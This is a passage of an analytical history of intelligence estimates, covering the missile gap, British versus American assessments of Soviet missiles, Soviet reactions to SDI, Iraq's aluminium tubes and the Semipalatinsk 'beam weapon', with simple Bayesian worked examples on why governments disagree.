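The September estimate came 17 months after the working group's report and 13 months after the first Corona film. Some of the delay was justified. Until the summer of 1961, the cameras had covered only part of the country and the analysts were still learning to read the pictures. They also knew from Soviet airfields and air defences that they might not have enough information to measure a construction programme until a year or two after it began. Failing to find sites in early 1960 therefore did not rule out construction that had begun in 1959.

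The rest is harder to excuse. Stoertz wrote that the estimators intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments", which is sensible for small pieces of news but a poor response to finding that the expected launch sites were missing. Kaplan adds that the CIA hesitated because it had no figure to replace the old one. He also thinks that a low number threatened the assumption, held by nearly everyone in the agencies, that the Soviets were building a force for a first strike. A few dozen missiles could not carry one out, so accepting the number meant reconsidering what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1957 analysts had avoided that question by shifting their expectations from bombers to missiles, but in 1961 they had no other weapon to shift them to.

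### Too low in the 1960s

After 1961 American analysts could count Soviet launchers well. The State Department's October 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, lists 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction, of which 105 to 120 were operational. It also confirms that the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 at only four launchers.

The drafters then forecast 400 to 700 operational launchers for mid-1969, and Soviet deployments exceeded such forecasts. Over the decade, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts underestimated Soviet launchers by about the same number as they had earlier overestimated them. The later errors were a much smaller share of the force, just as an error of 150 launchers is a much smaller share of 1,000 than of 4.

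Projections for the next year or two were more accurate than those for later years, because satellites could photograph a launch complex during the 18 months or more that it took to build. For later years, analysts had to rely on what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. In 1960 most of them had assumed that the Soviets were pushing to build a force that could cripple SAC. In 1963 they wrote that the Soviets did not seem to be trying to match the United States in numbers, and that missile defences, space and the civilian economy would compete for the money. They did not foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

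## Why two governments read the same evidence differently

While American agencies argued over the missile gap, British analysts were studying the same Soviet missiles with much the same raw intelligence. Their estimates of the ICBM force were more accurate than the American ones, but their estimates of the shorter-range missiles that could hit Britain were poor for most of the period. This comparison is about as close as historians usually get to a natural experiment. Because the evidence was roughly the same, most of the difference between the British and American estimates must have come from something else.

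Huw Dylan, a historian of British intelligence, compared the two sets of estimates and attributes the difference to the assumptions British and American analysts made and to a degree of conservatism in both establishments. *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a thesis on British intelligence about Soviet bombers and missiles, shows how much the allies shared. From 1949 their rocket specialists met to pool what they had learned, chiefly from German engineers whom the Soviets had put to work and later sent home. American radar in Turkey tracked Soviet tests from 1955, and O'Daly thinks it highly likely that Britain received the data. Britain flew two of the U-2 missions over the Soviet Union, and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, intercepted transmissions from Soviet missile tests.

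The two governments' evidence did not overlap completely. In 1961 Britain began to watch Soviet tests with its own long-range radar on Cyprus. Many British intelligence files remain closed, so nobody can list exactly what each side held. The two sets of analysts also knew each other's opinions. In 1960 the British agreed with the Americans that Soviet test crews could fire a few development missiles in an emergency.

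### A longer wait between test and deployment

The main British estimates came from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brought together the military and civilian intelligence departments. In April 1960 British intelligence judged that the Soviet ICBM was in "an advanced state of development", might be in limited production, and could enter service in 1961 or 1962. Two months earlier the American agencies had forecast 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1960.

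According to Dylan, as O'Daly reports, the British generally expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it. That one assumption can produce a large difference in numbers, because

missiles built by a given date = monthly output × months since production began

Two analysts can agree about every radar track of a Soviet missile test and still make forecasts that differ by a factor of four. Suppose that in mid-1959 both think a factory could build ten missiles a month, and each has to forecast the total for mid-1961. One thinks production is starting now, which gives 240 missiles. The other expects the engineers to spend another 18 months on tests first, which leaves six months of production and 60 missiles.

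The British also gave less weight to Soviet boasts. On 8 February 1960, the day before the American agencies approved their estimate, Major General Kenneth Strong wrote to the Minister of Defence about Khrushchev's claim that one factory had produced 250 long-range rockets in a year. Strong, who ran the Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), an office serving all the armed forces, thought Khrushchev was exaggerating. His bureau also called Sputnik a "tremendous technical achievement" but warned against using it to measure Soviet skill with ICBMs. When a Soviet probe struck the moon in September 1959, the bureau noted that the moon was a much easier target than a place thousands of miles away on Earth. O'Daly suggests that Sputnik caused no panic in Britain partly because the country had already lived through German V-2 attacks.

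The British record on ICBMs was better than the American one, but not especially good. In a May 1959 paper, the JIC said the Soviets might have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962, when they actually had 38 launchers in the middle of that year. In February 1962, with satellite photographs and Penkovsky's reports, the committee expected 12 to 20 missiles that year and perhaps 85 to 100 the next. The first figure was too low, and the second was close to the 91 launchers of mid-1963. Before the satellites, the British were better at estimating when the missiles would arrive than how many there might eventually be.

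### Was the British machinery better?

Dylan's research on the JIB supports an explanation that flatters the British. According to *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, a review of his book in Reviews in History, the bureau outperformed its American counterparts on the missile gap. O'Daly also finds little sign that the needs of the armed services or industry swayed the British assessments.

Aldrich (1998), in *British intelligence and the Anglo-American 'Special Relationship' during the Cold War*, writes that Britain came out of the Second World War with a stronger central committee than the United States had. The United States had more money and fiercer rivalry between its services, and the CIA could not impose order on them. Strong, who was on friendly terms with the CIA, wrote that the agency had "very largely failed to achieve centralisation".

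Britain had not centralised much either. The service chiefs kept separate army, navy and air intelligence staffs for nearly two decades, until Strong took charge of a combined Defence Intelligence Staff in 1964. Dylan (2010) argues in *The Joint Intelligence Bureau* that the bureau was essentially a compromise between those who wanted to centralise military intelligence and those who wanted to keep the services independent. In 1960 Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer reviewed the system and proposed centralising work on missiles. He doubted that any air force could "dispassionately" assess rockets, which threatened its reason for existing. The Air Ministry was furious, and replied that discussion in the JIC would expose any bias.

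Templer implied that the Royal Air Force (RAF) would underestimate Soviet missiles to protect its bombers. The US Air Force, which was building missiles as well as bombers, had gained from high estimates. If Templer was right, the British were partly lucky, because their air force's bias pushed its estimates closer to the truth.

Aldrich gives another reason to suspect luck. British analysts tended to underestimate the Soviet Union, and a habit of guessing low can produce a good estimate when the true number is only four. In 1945 British planners assumed that the Soviet Union would not be ready for war for at least ten years, partly because they thought Soviet science was backward. Some of the reports reaching London were openly racist, and one described the Russians as "a primitive and largely Asiatic race". The JIC thought 1954 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, a year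 later than the Americans did, although another British forecast had put it as early as January 1951. In 1950 British chiefs were horrified to learn from the Korean War that the Soviet MiG-15 fighter was faster than anything Britain was building.

### Missiles that could reach London

The shorter-range missiles provide a test of the institutional explanation. If good institutions had produced Britain's better ICBM estimate, they should have done at least as well on the weapons that mattered most to Britain.

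In September 1959 an agent photographed eight long trailers on a Soviet military train at Frankfurt an der Oder, on East Germany's border with Poland. Analysts matched them to trailers that had carried SS-3 missiles through Moscow in a 1957 parade. The SS-3 had a range of about 650 nautical miles, enough to reach Britain from East Germany. The JIC also noted wagons of liquid oxygen, which the missile burned with its fuel, and concluded that the Soviets intended to equip their forces in Germany with the SS-3. The Soviets did station medium-range missiles in East Germany for a short time that year.

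The committee then estimated that the Soviets might have 700 to 800 of these missiles in total. Later research puts the number deployed at 48. The committee's reasoning resembled that of the Americans about ICBMs. In December 1957, British analysts had told the prime minister that the Soviets had the industrial capacity to make as many missiles as they needed, but the analysts admitted that they had no evidence of production rates, locations or units. With so little evidence, it was easy to treat an estimate of Soviet capacity as an estimate of actual production.

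Britain was developing its own missile, Blue Streak, and the RAF planned to keep about 100 of them in underground silos. The plan made sense only if the silos could survive a surprise attack. In 1959 a committee under Sir Richard Powell, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, studied whether they could, with instructions to assume the worst. It supposed that by 1965 the Soviets could attack with 300 to 400 missiles, each with a three-megaton warhead and as accurate as Western ones. Such an attack would destroy 95 percent of the force. The government cancelled Blue Streak in April 1960.

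By 1965 the Soviets had 608 of the newer SS-4 missiles, more than Powell's committee had supposed. But the SS-4 typically missed by 1.24 nautical miles, twice the distance in the committee's calculation. The number of warheads needed to destroy a hardened silo rises roughly with the square of the miss distance, so the Soviets would have needed 1,200 to 1,600 missiles instead of 300 to 400. By this rough estimate their force was too small, even before allowing for its smaller warheads. Like the analysts of the Soviet bomb, the committee had based an assumption about Soviet engineers on Western experience.

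The Air Ministry had argued that the Soviets would need at least eight warheads for each silo, or about 800 in all, and that Blue Streak would survive. Its estimate was closer to the truth, though the ministry badly wanted the missile. Its opponents had interests too. The Treasury wanted to save money, and the Navy wanted Polaris submarines instead. Cost probably mattered as much as the threat. Assuming the worst was also a defensible way to plan a deterrent, as long as nobody mistook the result for a forecast.

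The British system did not guarantee good estimates. It seems to have worked best on the number of Soviet ICBMs, a question in which nobody in London had a stake. No British service was asking for a weapon whose justification depended on that number, and the JIC did not expect the Soviets to use ICBMs against Britain or Western Europe. The medium-range missiles endangered British cities, the bomber bases and Blue Streak, but they were also harder to count because they were smaller and easier to move than the first ICBM. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of what Britain had at stake from the difficulty of the question.

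### One speech, three capitals

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars. Officials in Washington, London and Moscow could all read the speech and follow the public argument among scientists about whether lasers and other beam weapons would work. Nobody had built such a defence, so spies could not find out what it would do.

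The American and Soviet governments both understood that a partial missile defence could help an attacker, but they disagreed about who might use it that way. A 1983 US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their own missile defences against a full American strike but would value them against a weakened retaliation. Reagan presented the Strategic Defense Initiative as a shield, but Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* shows that the Soviets applied the same logic to the United States. They concluded that Reagan's defence would be most useful after an American first strike had destroyed many of their missiles. The United States was also modernizing its nuclear forces and preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, which made the programme look like part of a plan.

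British leaders worried instead that SDI might lead the Soviets to expand their own defences, which could stop the warheads from Britain's few submarines. *The Wilson Government and British Responses to Anti-Ballistic Missiles, 1964-1970* examines how Soviet defences had already threatened the credibility of the British deterrent in the 1960s. In December 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher supported Reagan's research but got him to agree that any deployment would be a matter for negotiation. In March 1985 her foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, warned against building a new Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

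Different groups in Moscow held different views. Podvig worked mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet leaders denounced the plan at once, but Kataev's notes show that none of about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983 dealt with it. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then concluded that even prototypes of such beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already tried and failed to use powerful lasers against warheads, in a programme that ended in 1978.

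The design bureaus, which developed Soviet weapons, saw SDI as an opportunity. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes they had promoted, D-20 for defences on the ground and SK-1000 for weapons in space. Most of the important projects in them were older than SDI. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher programme, even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks this was probably a way of securing more reliable funding. One bureau with no intercontinental missile in development proposed one with a gliding warhead as an answer to the American defence. Podvig considers this the bureau's way of getting a missile project.

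Soviet leaders worried about the arms race and its cost but had no alternative to the defence industry's plan. Podvig argues that they opposed SDI partly because they doubted they could restrain their own defence industry if the American programme continued. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, they asked for ways to defeat the American system cheaply. Proposals included decoys, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets estimated that the anti-satellite programme would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. In 1987 Moscow effectively dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

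This is strong evidence that Soviet experts didn't expect SDI to work soon, but weaker evidence about what the leaders privately feared, because one adviser's files record official decisions better than anxieties. Some Americans still credit the programme with more influence. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, though his position means he isn't a neutral judge.

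### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

These cases suggest five reasons why governments disagree about a dangerous technology. Each leaves different traces.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Radar or spies that only one ally has | The disagreement shrinks when the governments share their evidence |
| Different assumptions | How long the Soviets would take to deploy a tested missile | It survives sharing, and changing one assumption in the calculation removes it |
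| Different exposure to harm | ICBMs for Washington, medium-range missiles for London | The governments give similar probabilities but prepare differently |
| Different institutions | The RAF, the US Air Force and the Soviet design bureaus | Offices inside one government disagree, each in line with its own interests |
| Public statements that differ from private belief | Soviet denials of research like SDI | Secret decisions or spending contradict the statements |

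Two governments can share evidence, reason well and still disagree. Suppose one starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a rival is building a large force, and the other with odds of 1 to 4. Both then receive a report that is eight times as likely if there is no such force. Their odds fall to 1 to 2 and 1 to 32, or probabilities of about 33 and 3 percent. The first government's odds are still 16 times the second's, as they were before the report, which suggests that they differ only in their starting assumptions. If the ratio changes after a shared report, they disagree about what the report means. Enough good evidence makes the starting assumptions unimportant. By April 1962 the JIC's count of 280 to 310 Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles matched the American one, and O'Daly thinks this was because both relied on the same satellite pictures and the same spy.

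Two governments that agree about a threat can appear to disagree because one has more to lose. Suppose both see a 15 percent chance of a weapon, and preparing costs each 5 units whether or not the weapon appears. One would lose 100 units if the weapon caught it unprepared, so it should prepare at any probability above 5 percent. The other would lose only 10, so it should wait until the probability passes 50 percent. An observer who sees that only the first is preparing might wrongly conclude that it has better intelligence or more nervous analysts. Asking both for a probability would show that they agree, unless fear has already raised the number, as it may have done in the British estimates of medium-range missiles.

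Two governments may also seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes a 1999 American estimate that gave both what foreign missile programmes "could" achieve and what was "most likely", but put the worst case first. If one government quotes what a programme could achieve and another quotes what is most likely, they may seem far apart even though they hold the same beliefs.

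What officials privately believe is hardest to establish during a live dispute, such as the present one over AI, because outsiders can't read the files. In December 1985 Soviet officials told reporters that their country did not plan its own Star Wars research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. The government had secretly approved D-20 and SK-1000 that July. Foreign analysts usually trust spending more than speeches, and here the spending did show that the officials' statement was false. But an American who had obtained the July decision could easily have mistaken the money for proof that Moscow expected SDI to work. A list of the projects would have helped prevent that mistake, because most of them had begun before Reagan's speech.

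## Why some beliefs survive contrary evidence

Enough good evidence should lead two observers to agree, whatever they first assumed, but it may not if they use a belief to interpret the evidence that is supposed to test it. The best-documented case is the belief that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, because much of the argument concerned an object that American analysts could measure and test.

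### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much larger than any intelligence service had suspected, and they did not want to be fooled again. Even so, as late as December 2000 they did not think Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild the programme.

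In March 2001, analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Each tube was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres in diameter, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, which gave the analysts samples.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors. Its analysts pointed to the alloy, the price, the secrecy of the purchase and the tight tolerances, which allowed only small errors in manufacture. The tubes' inner diameter also nearly matched that of a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed with the CIA.

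Analysts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq probably wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. In May 2001 they reported that Iraq had already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in a rocket called the Nasser 81, and had declared this to international inspectors in 1996. They also thought the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled to make good centrifuge rotors. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq reports the laboratories' calculation that a centrifuge Iraq had built before 1991 with German help could enrich uranium four to five times as fast as one made from the tubes. They also calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of the slower machines to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run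 that many.

The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency sided with the Energy analysts. But the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on foreign conventional weapons, thought the tubes were poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The center's two main rocket analysts later admitted that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81 or the tolerances of the Italian Medusa rocket that Iraq had copied. One CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down on the grounds that it had already judged what the tubes were for.

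Every agency agreed that Iraq could use the aluminum tubes in centrifuges, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took this as evidence that it intended to. But by Bayes' rule, they also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes if it wanted them for rockets.

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of centrifuges. He thinks rocket engineers would reorder the size they already used 90 percent of the time. Centrifuge designers might choose the same size by accident 1 percent of the time, and he allows a 10 percent chance that they would copy the rocket's dimensions on purpose, as a cover. Together these give about an 11 percent chance that centrifuge designers would order that size.

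Likelihood ratio in favour of rockets: 0.90 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 8.
New odds on centrifuges: 4 to 8, a probability of about 33 percent.

An analyst who still believed the tubes were for centrifuges would have to think it much more than 10 percent likely that Iraq had deliberately copied a rocket design as cover. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, later explained why rockets would have been a poor cover. Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind, and United Nations sanctions barred these tubes whatever their purpose.

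### Two incompatible arguments, one conclusion

In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. As section 1 described, the State Department's bureau rejected both this judgement and the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy rejected only the claim about the tubes. A September 2002 record, the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), shows that the department's intelligence office accepted that Iraq was reviving the programme but rejected the main argument for that view.

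| Agency | Did Iraq want the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq reviving its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | No |

The CIA and the Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but their arguments undermined each other. The CIA would have dropped the conclusion if it had accepted the department's view of the aluminum tubes, and the department would have dropped it if it had accepted the CIA's view of the other evidence. The phrase "most agencies" hid this disagreement from readers.

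The other evidence was weak. Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, which have civilian uses, and had reassigned some of its nuclear scientists. The Energy analysts also relied on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, though no other agency gave these reports much weight. When the IAEA examined the documents behind them, it immediately saw that they were forgeries. One said a meeting took place on a Wednesday, but the date it gave was a Friday.

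Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and traced the tight tolerances to orders to improve the rocket. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that the tubes had any other purpose. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, agreed that rockets were the best explanation. It found no design for an 81-millimetre rotor. It did find some oddities. For example, Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy finer ones abroad. The group attributed these oddities mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared the minister in charge and tightened the specifications to protect themselves or look effective.

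Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets. CIA analysts had accepted this by March 2005, but the agency had still not published a correction.

### When hiding explains everything

The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee and the presidential commission identified the same root problem. Analysts presumed that Iraq was concealing weapons, so they dismissed evidence that it had none. The CIA and the Army's center called the rocket explanation a cover story. Officials running a secret centrifuge programme might well have told the same lie, so the explanation was only weak evidence for rockets. But it couldn't be evidence for centrifuges, because officials who wanted only rockets would have given it too.

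Several human sources told American intelligence before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. According to the WMD Commission, intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not reviving its nuclear programme. But denying that Iraq was reviving the programme was likely to make a source seem unreliable.

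The analysts had good grounds for suspicion. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and obstructed them even when it had little left to hide. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his chemical and biological stocks in 1991 to escape sanctions, but had kept others uncertain about it, mainly to deter Iran. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that he had halted the programmes, and his own generals were surprised to hear it in late 2002. The commission therefore blamed analysts for never considering that Saddam had given up his weapons, rather than for failing to discover it. In 12 years they did not produce a single paper on the possibility. The intelligence officer responsible for the region said that such a paper would have been hard to publish even as a deliberate exercise in contrarian thinking.

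A search can miss a well-hidden weapon, so finding nothing may barely lower the odds that one exists, as in the dispute over unseen Soviet launch sites. Finding nothing cannot raise those odds, though some analysts have reasoned as if it could. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems. The Air Force decided that it had none and that the Soviets were already deploying it. But the Air Force would probably not have taken a burst of tests as a sign that deployment was far off, so it should not have taken the pause as a sign that deployment had begun.

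### Judgments built on other judgments

The WMD Commission uses "layering" to mean building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. In spring 2002, satellites photographed trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots, and analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. They then inferred that the weapons had already reached the army's supply units, and from that, that Iraq had made much of its stockpile within the past year. If an analyst is 80 percent sure of each step, given the one before, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the trucks had probably been doing routine work with conventional munitions.

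Between 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, but the analysts studying the pictures did not know how much the coverage had grown. They saw more activity and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but much of the increase they saw may have come from the extra pictures.

Analysts also carried confidence from one subject to another. Those who worked on chemical weapons (CW) had been coming to think that Iraq's programme was small. Then reports arrived that Iraq was making biological weapons (BW) agents in mobile laboratories. The chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. One of them told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence".

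Almost all the information about the mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service was questioning. The Americans circulated nearly 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, but he had made the story up. Ordinary CIA reports at that time often did not show whether a series came from one source or several. This matters because, if each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, five independent reports multiply the odds that a claim is true by 32, while five reports from one man repeating himself multiply them by only about 2.

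### Specialists and lost caveats

The American coordination process gave the relevant specialists no extra weight. A senior official complained to the commission that "the FBI has the same vote as the DOE", even on nuclear technology. The interagency committee of nuclear experts might have clarified the dispute over the tubes, but several attempts to convene it in the weeks before the 2002 estimate failed.

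Deferring to specialists would have done less to settle the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes than it seems. The Department of Energy was the best-qualified office on rotors and was right, but the Army's center, the best-qualified on rockets, was badly wrong because its analysts were used to Soviet weapons and had not looked up the Iraqi ones. It would have been more useful to ask which office had compared the tubes with an actual Iraqi rocket, which was the Department of Energy.

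Judgments also lost caveats as they moved from long papers to short ones. The 2002 estimate's drafters admitted that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than the agencies had known before the Gulf War, but they put this on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was reviving the programme. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes the Senate committee's finding that the White Paper, a public version released the same month, exaggerated the evidence Congress had received days earlier. Part of the cause was clerical, because officials had begun the public paper in May, before the secret one existed, and removed phrases such as "we assess" when they tried to make the two match.

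President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the Energy and State departments' dissent from the majority view on Iraq's aluminum tubes, according to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006). Three months later, he said in his State of the Union address that Iraq was buying the tubes to build a nuclear weapon, as Mother Jones points out.

### Did political pressure cause the error?

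The official inquiries did not find that the White House had shaped the intelligence to its wishes, though the president's speech invites that suspicion. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely, and they all denied that political pressure had changed their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman also concluded, after confidential interviews, that it had not. Carafano (2004), in *The Senate Intelligence Report*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reads the Senate committee's report as offering no evidence of political influence on the analysis.

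The dates support the inquiries. The CIA told senior officials in April 2001 that the tubes had little use outside uranium enrichment, five months before the attacks of 11 September and more than a year before the administration's public case for war. Pressure from the campaign for war therefore can't explain that judgment.

The inquiries' method had limits, though. The commissioners did not take testimony under oath, and they relied heavily on people's accounts of their own motives. An Energy Department analyst who helped coordinate the 2002 estimate said there had been no political pressure, but also that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was reviving its programme. The intelligence officer for the region described a climate in which war seemed inevitable, and the commission accepted that this climate made analysts too willing to believe dubious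 reports. Whether that counts as political influence depends partly on how the term is defined.

Pressure on analysts is easier to see after they had formed the judgment. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, reported that officials presented the tubes in September 2002 as though nobody disagreed. Several government analysts told the group that they were under pressure to say nothing in public. Former CIA director George Tenet answered such criticism in the New York Times investigation *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004), saying that the administration had received the "alternative views".

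After the invasion, two CIA analysts pressed the agency to reassess its claims, one about Curveball and the other about chemical weapons. Their managers made both leave the weapons centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called it "tortured logic" to blame this on bad management rather than politics. One biological analyst told the commission that managers had worried about how a retreat would look "downtown", meaning at the White House. This is good evidence that politics slowed the correction in 2003 and 2004, but it does little to explain why the CIA misjudged the tubes in 2001. Joshua Rovner's theory that leaders pressure intelligence agencies once they have publicly committed themselves therefore fits the public case for war and its aftermath better than the original mistake.

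Some of the pressure to conform came from ordinary office life. In April 2004, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic branch.

### The beam weapon that was a rocket

In the 1970s some Americans continued to believe that the Soviets had a beam weapon, even though the president, the defence secretary and the CIA all rejected the idea. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had been watching a site near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan since 1973. He concluded that the Soviets were building a weapon there to destroy missiles with a beam of charged particles. After failing to persuade his colleagues, he retired in January 1977 and argued his case publicly. That May the magazine Aviation Week announced a Soviet breakthrough, and the New York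 Times (1977) repeated the claim.

*The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares the clues with what American visitors learned when they toured the site in September 1992. The Soviets had been testing nuclear rocket engines there, which produce thrust by heating hydrogen in a reactor and expelling it.

| What the Americans detected | What Keegan's side took it for | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A thick-walled building 700 feet long | A housing for an accelerator and its power supply | A hall serving three test reactors |
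| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, buried in granite | Stores for the energy of nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Rail cars of liquid hydrogen | Coolant for pumping out the beam tubes | Supplies for the tanks |
| Rings of precisely placed sensors | Instruments to track the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames with traces of tritium | Energy released in beam tests | Exhaust from the reactors |

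Some analysts had at first thought the sensors were safety equipment for tracking hydrogen clouds, which was close to the truth. Others decided that the sensors were placed too precisely for that. Analysts of the Iraqi tubes made the same mistake when they took precision as a sign of a sinister purpose.

Keegan had an answer for each clue, but each answer required another assumption. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that a theory that needed a whole group of worst-case guesses was never right, even if a single such guess might be. But the sceptics had no explanation of their own. The CIA called the site Unidentified Research and Development Facility Three, and Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, and there was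 no obvious mission for such an engine. Without that hypothesis, large hydrogen flames could look like strong evidence for a beam.

The Soviets did try to hide the reactor tests, timing them to avoid American satellites. They also ran some laser experiments at the site, so the association with beam weapons had some basis. American intelligence reported half a dozen or more tests around 1976 that do not match the dates the Soviets later gave, and Pike could not explain the discrepancy.

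The belief affected policy despite the official rejections. Pike credits Keegan's campaign with the political push for a large expansion of American beam research under President Jimmy Carter, who had dismissed the claim. That work later became the basis of Reagan's missile defence programme. In the 1980s, young Soviet scientists reportedly arrived at Semipalatinsk hoping to work on "Keegan's beam" and were disappointed to find it didn't exist.

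### Materials, recipes and skill

Spies can intercept tubes and steel spheres, and satellites can photograph them. The WMD Commission found that in the late 1990s American intelligence collectors concentrated on Iraq's purchasing networks, although buying equipment is very different from having a working weapon. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how science and intelligence interact, found a similar bias in assessments of biological weapons. According to Patel's write-up of a talk Vogel gave in October 2013, analysts focus on codified knowledge, which people can write down, and forget tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is hands-on skill learned through practice, such as noticing that a culture of bacteria is going wrong before any instrument shows it.

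Leaving skill out of a threat estimate can change it greatly. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten delicate steps. An experienced team that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will complete all ten on about 60 percent of its attempts. A new team that has the same equipment and instructions but succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time will complete all ten on about 0.6 percent. An analyst who counts only materials and recipes will rate the two teams as equally dangerous.

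Overlooking the skill needed to build a weapon also protects a belief. An analyst who assumes that anyone with the ingredients can make a weapon, but finds none, can conclude only that somebody has hidden it or decided not to build it. Once he allows that the programme may be stuck, he has another plausible explanation. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's nuclear expertise had decayed after 1991 as scientists changed jobs or left the country. The 2002 estimate had treated the reassignment of some of these scientists as a sign that the programme was reviving.

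According to a Georgia Tech notice, Vogel's 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* traces how social factors, from the laboratory bench to national politics, shaped American assessments of the Soviet anthrax programme, the supposed Iraqi mobile laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. A Belfer Center policy brief concludes that analysts should examine the unwritten knowledge behind a worrying experiment as well as the published method. This is harder than counting equipment, because skill leaves few traces that a satellite or customs officer can detect. Considering such knowledge can also make a threat look greater, since an experienced team may need little new equipment to start again.

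Thinking about skill does not guarantee a good answer either. In the argument about the tubes, the CIA's analysts knew that aluminium was a poor choice for a modern centrifuge, but reasoned that Iraq would fall back on older aluminium designs because it had never built anything better without foreign experts. The Energy analysts expected Iraq to return to the more advanced German-style machine. Both groups were guessing how Iraqi engineers, who had stopped building centrifuges in 1991, would build one.

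## How accurate and how confident officials are

Historians often study the missile gap and Iraq's aluminum tubes because those estimates were publicly shown to be wrong. Few books cover estimates that proved correct, so famous cases can't show how often officials are right. Measuring that requires many judgments, each with a stated probability and an answer that is now known.

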